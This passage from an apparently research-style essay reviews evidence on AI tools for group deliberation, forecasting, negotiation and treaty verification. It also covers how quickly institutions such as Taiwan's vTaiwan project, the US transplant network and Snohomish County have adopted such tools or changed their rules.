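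Others object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's criticism that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes between discovering a consensus and generating one. An AI system discovers a consensus when it reveals that most residents already support a cycle lane, but if it writes a new transport policy for them to approve, it generates the consensus and may end up doing their thinking for them.

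The distinction is useful but hard to apply to the Habermas Machine, which writes new text based on what people have said and then lets them criticise it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. They also accept that meeting in person has benefits their procedure lacks, and recommend using the procedure as one part of a larger process.

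Sætra's criticism is strongest where people have to go on living or working together. Residents of a divided village may need to trust one another more than they need a well-written consensus statement about the new road, though a ministry that wants to know what thousands of people could accept may care more about the statement. The two approaches can also be combined. *Beyond Moderation* describes "Dynamic Deliberation", in which people hold an online discussion and vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds.

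### Reflecting before a discussion

AI can also prepare people to talk to one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive public health insurance, or letting police use live facial recognition.

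Before the discussion, everyone read a neutral summary of the policy and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, knowledge and assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not push anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

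The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments and tried to find common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups therefore did better than the typical video group. There was no detectable difference between the groups that had reflected in writing and those that had watched the video.

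The benefit came from groups with people on both sides, where the gain over the video was 0.38. Groups without opposing sides showed no measurable gain. This makes sense, since thinking about an opponent's reasons is most useful when an opponent is present.

The trial partly answers Sætra's objection, because people talked to one another and the researchers asked about empathy. After reflecting, chatbot users felt more empathy for their opponents, and thought they understood their opponents' reasons better, than people who had reflected in writing. These differences were small, and most had faded by the end of the discussion. Written reflection left people with more extreme opinions than the video did, perhaps because people who reason alone tend to look for arguments for their own side.

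The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards new opinions. From start to finish, its users moved 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.79 for people who watched the video. The chatbot users changed their minds earlier, with 30% shifting before the discussion began, compared with 17% of the video group.

The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so if people picked up the chatbot's way of arguing, the model might have given them higher scores for it. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That agreement makes this bias less likely to explain the whole result, but independent human scoring of full discussions would be more convincing.

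Other experiments have improved conversations without persuading people of a particular view. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested to one person in an online political argument how to phrase messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments, with 4,397 people in total, in which a bot raised arguments that a group had missed. The bot widened the discussion even when people knew it was AI.

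Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used AI to let people practise finding consensus. Forty-four students drafted policies and saw how much support an AI system predicted from 90 people it had interviewed. Students who could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views reported understanding other perspectives better, and they acknowledged more of those perspectives in their proposals. The evidence is preliminary because the study had so few students.

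### Automating the moderator

Stanford University's online deliberation platform puts 8 to 15 people in a video call and does much of a moderator's routine work. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it manages a queue of speakers, keeps the group to its agenda and privately encourages quiet people to speak. It can also suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed. It does not draft consensus statements or ask people to agree. Instead, organisers poll participants before and after the discussion.

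More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The best test of whether it can replace a human moderator comes from Finland. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A randomised trial in Nepal compared in-person meetings with the platform, which technical constraints limited to audio, and mostly reached the same result.

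With about 220 people in each Finnish setting, a difference of up to a fifth of a standard deviation could easily go unnoticed, so similar results don't prove that the effects were identical. The trials suggest that software can manage turns and agendas about as well as a person, at least judging by opinion change. Unlike the Habermas Machine experiments, they provide no evidence on whether AI can write a good compromise.

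AI moderators that only match human ones are still valuable because they make larger mini-publics affordable. Dahl's imagined assembly of a thousand people would need 100 moderators if it met in groups of ten. An assembly that large would also be more representative, because support for a policy among a thousand randomly chosen people would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the public's, compared with about 15 for a group of 40.

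However, random invitations do not guarantee a random group. The Finnish organisers sampled 30,000 people to find 671 participants, about 2%. Meeting online can make it easier for carers and people in remote areas to join, but harder for people with slow internet or no quiet room. It also removes the shared meals and coffee breaks where, as Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge, people often come to understand each other.

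### AI delegates

All these tools still take people's time. If a million people each spent 15 minutes on a question with the Habermas Machine, they would spend 250,000 hours in total. HABERMOLT, a public website, is meant to avoid this by having AI systems deliberate on people's behalf. It offers mass participation in Fishkin's sense if the AI delegates represent their users well.

In *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it looks for open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf, can propose a group statement, and ranks the proposals. The system uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from these rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to have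 misrepresented them.

By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. On average, agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked only from their notes than when they first interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with "Technical safety governance is".

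Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, gave opinions that were just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that agents fall back on the AI's default views. The evidence is limited, because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who chose to give those interviews may differ from the other users. But it suggests a serious problem for equality. If a thousand delegates mostly express the default views of the same few models, the companies that train those models may have more influence than the users.

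Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing group statements and found that none was best at both reflecting the delegates' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. For example, the statement "Public transport should serve everyone" might win broad support without helping a policymaker decide where to run buses.

AI delegates may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave AI agents the beliefs that people had brought to a group puzzle and let the agents discuss it. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the people had, and strong agreement did not reliably mean the answer was right. A government that used such agents to test a proposal could easily overestimate how much of the public would accept it.

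### How a neutral facilitator can steer a group

A facilitator can influence a decision without anyone intending it to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations among charities after five minutes of discussion. In the larger of their two experiments, an AI facilitator either summarised the discussion or asked questions when it seemed to be going wrong. Other rounds had no facilitator.

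The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because the groups already agreed so well that there was little room to improve. But with the AI that asked questions, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than they did without a facilitator. The same shift in a £10 million city budget would move £550,000.

Nobody had told the AI to favour or oppose a charity. The transcripts suggest that it sometimes repeated one person's unusual proposal in a tidy summary, which may have made the proposal seem more reasonable or given the others a number to start from. The researchers did not design the experiment mainly to look for such shifts, so their exact size is uncertain.

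Participants still liked the AI. Many who preferred having a facilitator said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not make contributions more equal, and participants wrote slightly fewer messages with it. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". An organiser who wanted a particular result might be able to steer a group further on purpose, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal it. A large assembly could check for steering by running some randomly chosen small groups without AI and comparing their decisions with the rest.

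### Agreement and the quality of decisions

Most experiments on AI-mediated deliberation have measured agreement, changes of opinion or the quality of the discussion. Institutional competence includes making sound decisions as well as reaching agreement. For example, five people who wrongly believe that a bridge is safe would get a perfect score on DeepMind's measure of agreement. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so it could turn their mistake into a clear and popular statement.

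To tell whether a group has decided well, researchers need a question with a known answer. Psychologists often use a "hidden profile", a task that gives each member some information the others lack. The best option is clear only when the members pool their information, but groups tend to discuss mostly what everyone already knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 281 five-person groups of US residents recruited online. Each group had to choose a host city for a sporting event. With each advantage counted as one point and each drawback as minus one, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but the facts each person was given made the runner-up look better. In some groups, an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons.

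The AI got people to share more information, but the groups did not make significantly better decisions. Human facilitators did not improve the decisions either. Hearing a fact is evidently not enough to improve a decision if people have already settled on a favourite and give the fact little weight.

A newer experiment had a better result. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, some with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an early consensus, but it was not told which candidate was best. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 (57%) did so in each of two setups, one where it wrote to the whole group and one where it wrote to each member privately.

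This is the strongest evidence here that AI can improve a group's decision. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the data fit anything from a slight increase in the odds of success to a sixfold one. Part of the improvement may also come from members agreeing more often rather than judging the candidates better. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. In some of them, the AI may have helped two members who already had the right answer persuade the third.

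Several differences could explain why this experiment succeeded and the one by Alsobay and colleagues did not. GPT-5 is a more capable model, and it intervened when it judged that a message would help, whereas the earlier facilitator wrote every 90 seconds. It could also challenge the group's favourite. But the task was easier in one respect, because the members of each group initially leaned towards different candidates rather than the same wrong one. Testing both facilitators on the same task could show whether the facilitator or the task made the difference.

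In both experiments, strangers met once, online, and the task had a correct answer by design. Córdova and colleagues say it remains open whether their facilitator would help coworkers who know each other, or groups whose question has no right answer. Many political questions partly lack a right answer because they depend on what people value, but they usually involve predictions too. A council considering a new bus route can disagree about how much the route is worth and still estimate how many people will use it. If randomly chosen committees used an AI facilitator and all committees, with or without one, recorded their estimates, researchers could compare the estimates with the number of passengers a year later.

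## Evidence on AI forecasting, negotiation and verification tools

Researchers test forecasters by comparing their estimates with what later happens. The evidence for AI forecasting is therefore much better than the evidence for AI tools for negotiating agreements or checking that countries keep them.

### How researchers score a forecast

The most common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − o)² across all questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

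For example, suppose a city official gives an 80% chance that a bridge will reopen by June, a 30% chance of a bus strike and a 10% chance of a flood. The bridge reopens, there is no strike, and the river floods. The three scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. The confident mistake about the flood makes the official's average worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%.

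The rule rewards honest forecasts. An official who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, and a worse 0.25 for saying 90%. But a forecaster who knows very little can still score well. In a 2025 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, about 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", so someone who answered 20% every time would have scored about 0.16 without reading the questions. Fair tests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

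### AI and the best human forecasters

Metaculus regularly tests AI systems against ten professional forecasters with strong records. In spring 2026, it asked 173 AI bots 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals.

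For this comparison, Metaculus uses logarithms instead of Brier scores. If the professionals gave the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability *p* and the bots gave it *q*, the professionals lead by 100 × ln(p/q) points. A 20-point lead is like the professionals giving the outcome 61% when the bots gave it 50%.

| Tournament | Professionals' average lead | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
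| July–September 2024 | 11.3 points | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The latest figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that buys AI forecasts needs to know which systems have good records.

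AI systems have also begun to win open contests. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) published standings from a month earlier, when a bot was leading with two people close behind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who finishes first, and the tie with the professionals is better evidence of skill.

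ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them to make the comparison.

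Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, calls this comparison unfair in *Not So Fast* (2026). It says superforecasters normally work in teams, but in 2024 they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but those had almost disappeared by spring.

Good Judgment's concern that AI systems copy market prices is more serious. Some ForecastBench questions include a prediction-market price, and an early model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Copying a good price is a sensible way to win a tournament, but it doesn't help a health ministry that wants to know whether a new clinic will shorten waiting lists, because there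 is no betting market on that question.

### Whether AI makes people better forecasters

Officials will probably use AI as an adviser before they let it forecast alone. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six outcomes for the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They randomly gave each person one of three chatbots: a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster, the same model told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before, or, for comparison, a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

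Participants who used either version of GPT-4 made errors 24% to 28% smaller than those of the comparison group. The bad adviser helped about as much as the good one, although its own forecast of arrivals by sea was nearly six times the true figure. When the researchers left out a question about Bitcoin that had produced extreme results, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Participants could enter any number, so even a bad adviser may have helped by suggesting a plausible range.

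AI can now forecast better than many of the people it advises, so people may make its forecasts worse. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked 77 adults in California to forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, some with AI and some without, but each person entered a separate forecast. Ming then grouped the people with AI by how they had used it.

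| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks they used the AI to confirm their opinions rather than to challenge them. Those who reasoned with it tended to be more curious and humbler about what they knew.

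This was a small pilot study, and the people who reasoned with AI might have forecast well anyway. But Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, also found that people added little to AI forecasts. They asked AI models and human evaluators to rank live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model ranked nearly four out of five pairs correctly, and no combination of people and AI beat it.

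If these results hold in government, giving every official a chatbot may achieve little. It might be safer to record the AI's forecast before anyone tells the AI what the minister expects, and to require officials to explain any change they make to the forecast.

### Rare events

Tournament questions usually resolve within months, and most concern fairly ordinary events. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that the world changes slowly and that good forecasters favour the status quo. This is good advice for forecasting car deliveries, but less so for judging whether AI is about to change the world.

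Catastrophes are difficult to forecast partly because it is hard to tell from scores who is good at it. For example, one forecaster might correctly give each of fifty unrelated dangers a 1% chance of happening this year, while another gives each 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster who underestimated the risks gets the better Brier score. An institution that chose its advisers by score would then choose the wrong one.

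Researchers can instead look for an earlier event that would change their estimate of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. Forecasters also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

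In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters' answers implied that these questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Such questions could help a regulator decide what to monitor. But this measure of informativeness depends on the superforecasters' beliefs about extinction, which nobody can check.

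### The effects of a policy

Governments mostly want to know what will happen if they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did much worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters.

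Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead, because governments often act when things are already going badly. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or fairly safe.

| | Chance that governments pause AI | Chance of catastrophe with a pause | Chance of catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

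The pause reduces the risk in both cases. But most pauses happen when AI is very dangerous, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 17% if governments pause and 11% if they don't. A minister who saw only those two numbers would conclude that pausing is harmful.

Alexander suggests that AI could deal with this by forecasting each case separately. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though he knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a saved game after changing one decision and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with a real country.

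Randomised trials provide a more realistic test because they measure what a policy causes. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of economic experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The models' errors were small across many kinds of policy. More capable models seemed to do better, although there were fewer experiments whose results they could not have seen in training. This is encouraging for a government choosing between job-training schemes, but it is weaker evidence about treaties or a national ban, which nobody can assign at random.

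AI may be particularly bad at forecasting its own progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic used an AI model to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One such surprise proves little, because events given a well-judged 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

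When he asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, they put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. He doubted that they could judge such an unusual event. Politicians who believed the forecast might also not bother to negotiate, which would make a treaty even less likely.

### Whether organisations act on good forecasts

The US intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts long before AI could provide them. From 2011 to 2015, their research agency IARPA ran a tournament on about 500 questions, such as whether a government would fall or a ceasefire would hold. A team of volunteers led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the competing teams after two years. For about a decade from 2010, the agencies also ran a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts could bet on similar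 questions. Neither project replaced the written assessments that presidents and ministers rely on.

Companies have had similar experiences. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets had squared errors up to 25% lower than the companies' experts. Google let its first market close anyway, and employees later started another. These projects provide good evidence about accuracy, but much less about how often forecasts changed decisions.

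An analyst has reasons to avoid numerical forecasts. If she writes that a coup "could" happen, nobody can show that she was wrong, but if she gives it a 10% chance and it happens, she may have to defend herself. Her forecast may also count against a policy that her minister has promised voters.

AI removes some of the practical obstacles to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI system that read 212 sources in five minutes and, for $8, estimated the chance of halving respiratory infections in the United States by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from another AI system and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. A team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Cheap forecasts could help a small agency that could not afford such a team. But the intelligence agencies had already paid for their forecasts, so cost was probably not the main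 reason they used them so little. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is also pessimistic, because he sees well-informed people repeat false claims that they could check with the chatbot on their phone.

### Negotiation tools

A negotiation over eight issues with three options each has 6,561 possible outcomes, and the delegates will discuss only a few of them. Forethought suggests that AI could explore many more and estimate which countries would support each one. For example, one country might care most about inspections and another about access to advanced chips. Both would then gain from a deal in which each conceded on the issue it cared less about.

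Companies and researchers have built AI negotiators, but mostly to bargain for one side. In its first trial, Walmart's automated negotiator reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it approached. In 2022, Meta tested an AI called Cicero in 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances to conquer Europe. Cicero scored more than twice the human average. MIT researchers later ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents designed by people. The friendlier agents generally got better results.

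These tests show that AI can bargain competently when the rules and rewards are clear. A treaty negotiator also has to find terms that the parties will keep for years as their governments and interests change. DeepMind's Habermas Machine is closer to a neutral mediator, but it only had to satisfy a few strangers who gave up nothing by agreeing.

### Verification tools

Software already helps monitor one kind of international agreement. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, records ground vibrations at stations around the world. A program called NET-VISA uses a statistical model of how those vibrations travel to work out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion. Human analysts then review the results.

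An agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify than a ban on underground nuclear tests, because a training run does not produce seismic waves that other countries can detect. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. An inspector could later repeat part of the training that the company had declared and check that the result matched the saved copy. This would reveal a false declaration about chips that inspectors knew about, but not a secret data centre using other chips.

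AI could do some of the inspecting. Forethought, for example, has proposed an AI inspector that would not reveal a laboratory's secrets. It would have to be extremely accurate, because violations may be rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 training runs, two of which break the agreement. If it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, it will raise about twelve alarms, of which about ten will be false. People could investigate each alarm, but they would then have to see the files that the AI was supposed to keep private. No country has yet relied on such an inspector to enforce an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists.

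### Foresight in a race

People who aren't trying to slow AI down will also have better tools. One company told Astral Codex Ten that its AI was beating the stock market by 25%, and another said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. As Tomasik warned, AI developers and armies could use the same forecasting systems. These buyers may also act on forecasts faster than a legislature, since they profit directly when the forecasts are right.

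Better information can also calm a race by showing that a rival is further behind than people feared, but it does not always do so. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

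## How fast institutions adopt tools and change

The tools-first view works only if institutions adopt good tools in time, and the institutions-first view works only if institutions themselves change in time. Even a tool that works may not change decisions. The United States built its Minuteman missiles despite having good evidence that it was already ahead. Organ transplants, taxi rules and county government provide some evidence about how long adoption and institutional change take.

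### Karnofsky's two objections

Holden Karnofsky doubts that slow reforms can affect AI. He thinks better institutions are a good goal and is excited about some of the work on them, but he gives two reasons for not making them his focus.

His first reason is that AI could become dangerous before institutional reforms bring results. For example, a legislature elected under the old voting system has to approve a new one. The country then has to hold an election under the new system, and the winners have to pass better laws, which have to take effect.

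His second reason is that it is very hard to find a reform that would improve decisions in general, because the long-run effects of any reform depend on circumstances that keep changing. For example, since 1970, US law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The requirement has stopped or improved some destructive projects, but it now also delays projects that would reduce carbon emissions, including power lines and the wind farms that hardly anyone was thinking about in 1970.

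A long pause in AI development would address the first objection but not the second, because circumstances have more time to change during a longer wait.

Karnofsky prefers to work out first which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help the world judge those measures and act on them. For example, if testing models before release turned out to be one of the best measures, a useful reform would give a regulator the power to demand tests and the staff to understand the results. The effects of such a reform are easier to predict than those of a new voting system, although experts may still be wrong about which tests matter.

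### The three-year estimate

In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that people should try to make humanity more competent at everything that affects how AGI turns out. The participant thought this would normally be nearly impossible, but is only very hard because AI that can help people reason and plan will arrive before AGI.

According to one reply, making humanity more competent is not a workable path to safety if less than about three years pass between AI that can dramatically improve institutions and AI that could cause human extinction. The reason given is that it is hard to imagine large institutions changing faster than that, even with AI's help.

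Three years is a guess, and there might be no gap at all. The first participant mentioned the objection that any AI able to make a big difference to human planning would have to plan better than people do, and would therefore be dangerous itself. That may be true of an AI that runs a government's foreign policy, but an AI can summarise 10,000 letters from the public for a ministry without planning better than people do.

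Douglas responds to worries about time by arguing that society makes poor use of the models it already has, and that the most advanced tools would need to reach only a few critical bodies. If he is right, the gap has already opened, and much of the work does not require changing a large institution. New organisations can move faster than the three-year estimate. The UK government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published the institute's first test results on leading models in May 2024. That took 13 months, but the institute could hire new people and had no old routines to change.

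However, in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas also names international coordination and democratic oversight as areas where adoption could be very difficult. Few people would need the tools in these areas, which makes the tools easier to distribute but gives each person more power to block them. A company can introduce a chatbot even if a tenth of its staff ignore it, but two governments cannot use an AI mediator in a negotiation if one of them objects.

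Douglas suggests testing weaker versions of AI tools early to make later adoption easier. For example, two foreign ministries could first use AI to compare drafts of a fishing agreement. They would then know something about the tool's mistakes before relying on it in talks about AI.

### Why one reform took twenty years and another took a week

The reform of US kidney allocation took 20 years. Procedures were slow, but the people designing the formula also had to weigh fairness against the number of years of life saved. An early proposal favoured patients who would gain the most years from a transplant. This would have saved more years in total, but it disadvantaged older patients, and officials worried that it might be illegal age discrimination.

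AI could have shortened some of the work, such as simulating the effects of each formula and summarising public comments. But if that work took, say, 5 of the 20 years, doing it instantly would still have left 15 years of negotiation, approval and implementation.

The same national transplant network has also changed a rule in about a week. In November 2017, a 21-year-old woman in New York who needed new lungs sued the government over a rule that offered donated lungs first to patients in the donor's local area, even if sicker patients lived just outside it. A court ordered an emergency review, and the network replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital.

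The lung reform was about a thousand times as fast as the kidney reform. It changed one geographical rule, the old boundaries were hard to defend, and a judge was waiting for an answer. An AI rule with these features might also pass quickly. A requirement to report serious incidents within 72 hours is closer to the lung rule. Deciding who should control superintelligence is closer to deciding the kidney formula, but has much more at stake.

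### How far deliberation tools have spread

Stanford's online deliberation platform is one of the more established tools. According to Gelauff and colleagues, small pilots began in 2018, and the first deliberations with at least 100 people followed in 2020. By the end of 2025 the platform had hosted 54 deliberations of that size, eleven of them about AI. The largest, in December 2022, brought together 7,863 people from 32 countries, speaking 19 languages, to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual worlds.

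The platform drew about 30,000 participants over eight years, which is impressive for a research project but small for a method of governing. That is fewer than 4,000 a year, and some of the deliberations were educational exercises for students. The number also measures use, which is much easier to achieve than influence over a decision.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 review produced with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common tools sort and summarise what citizens write, answer their questions or translate. Local governments have led adoption, although more national governments are now developing strategies or shared tools.

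In the review's chapter on risks, *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*, the OECD classes 32 of the 50 uses as pilots or one-off projects. It found its cases through desk research and warns against generalising from them. Since successful projects attract more publicity than abandoned ones, the share of trials that never become routine could be higher than these cases suggest.

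Some of the tools save time. In Cambridge, UK, AI roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 public consultation, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026). That helps a small council, but if the analysis had taken six weeks of a two-year planning process, halving it would bring the decision forward by only three weeks.

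### What became law in Taiwan

Taiwan is the usual example of a government that listened to an online consultation. In 2014, volunteer programmers and government officials began a project called vTaiwan to discuss new laws in public. For some subjects they used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. Participants cannot reply to one another, which removes much of the incentive to start a fight. Polis uses statistics to group people who vote alike, then highlights statements that several groups support.

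In 2015, vTaiwan held a consultation about Uber, whose drivers were competing with taxis but had no taxi licences. The company's supporters and opponents agreed on several points, including that passengers should have insurance. Taiwan's government had promised in advance to use any points of consensus in its talks with Uber and the taxi industry. In 2016, it created a new category of taxi that customers could book through an app. A later vTaiwan discussion contributed to a 2017 law that lets financial companies test new services under relaxed rules.

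By contrast, online alcohol sales were still illegal years after a 2016 consultation about them. Participants had taken only a few weeks to agree on safeguards, such as having buyers collect their purchases from shops that could check their age. But the government had no duty to adopt vTaiwan's recommendations, and the project lost momentum after its early successes.

Supporters of vTaiwan say that about 80% of the 26 issues it had considered by 2018 led to government action, but "action" covers much more than passing a law. Officials also helped choose the issues, so they may have sent vTaiwan the ones they already wanted to act on.

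Taiwan's government later used the Stanford platform. In March 2024, 468 people met online for two hours to discuss how to regulate AI. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the deliberation with helping to shape an anti-fraud law that the legislature passed that July. Four months is very fast for a law, but scam advertisements had already angered the public, so the legislature might have acted quickly without the deliberation.

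### A county decides how to use AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, tried to improve its rules on AI without waiting for new technology. In August 2025, journalists reported that city employees in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The story led the county council to support a citizens' assembly on how the county itself should use AI.

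KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how the organisers sent letters to thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. Twenty-nine people met over three weekends in spring 2026 and received $500 each. They included a retired engineer, a social worker, a software engineer who used AI every day and a school employee who was "very against AI".

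The members soon learned that the county was already using AI to read licence plates, train employees and help emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were surprised, and one asked why they were there. Public employees had adopted AI quickly, but the county was slower to ask residents which uses they would accept.

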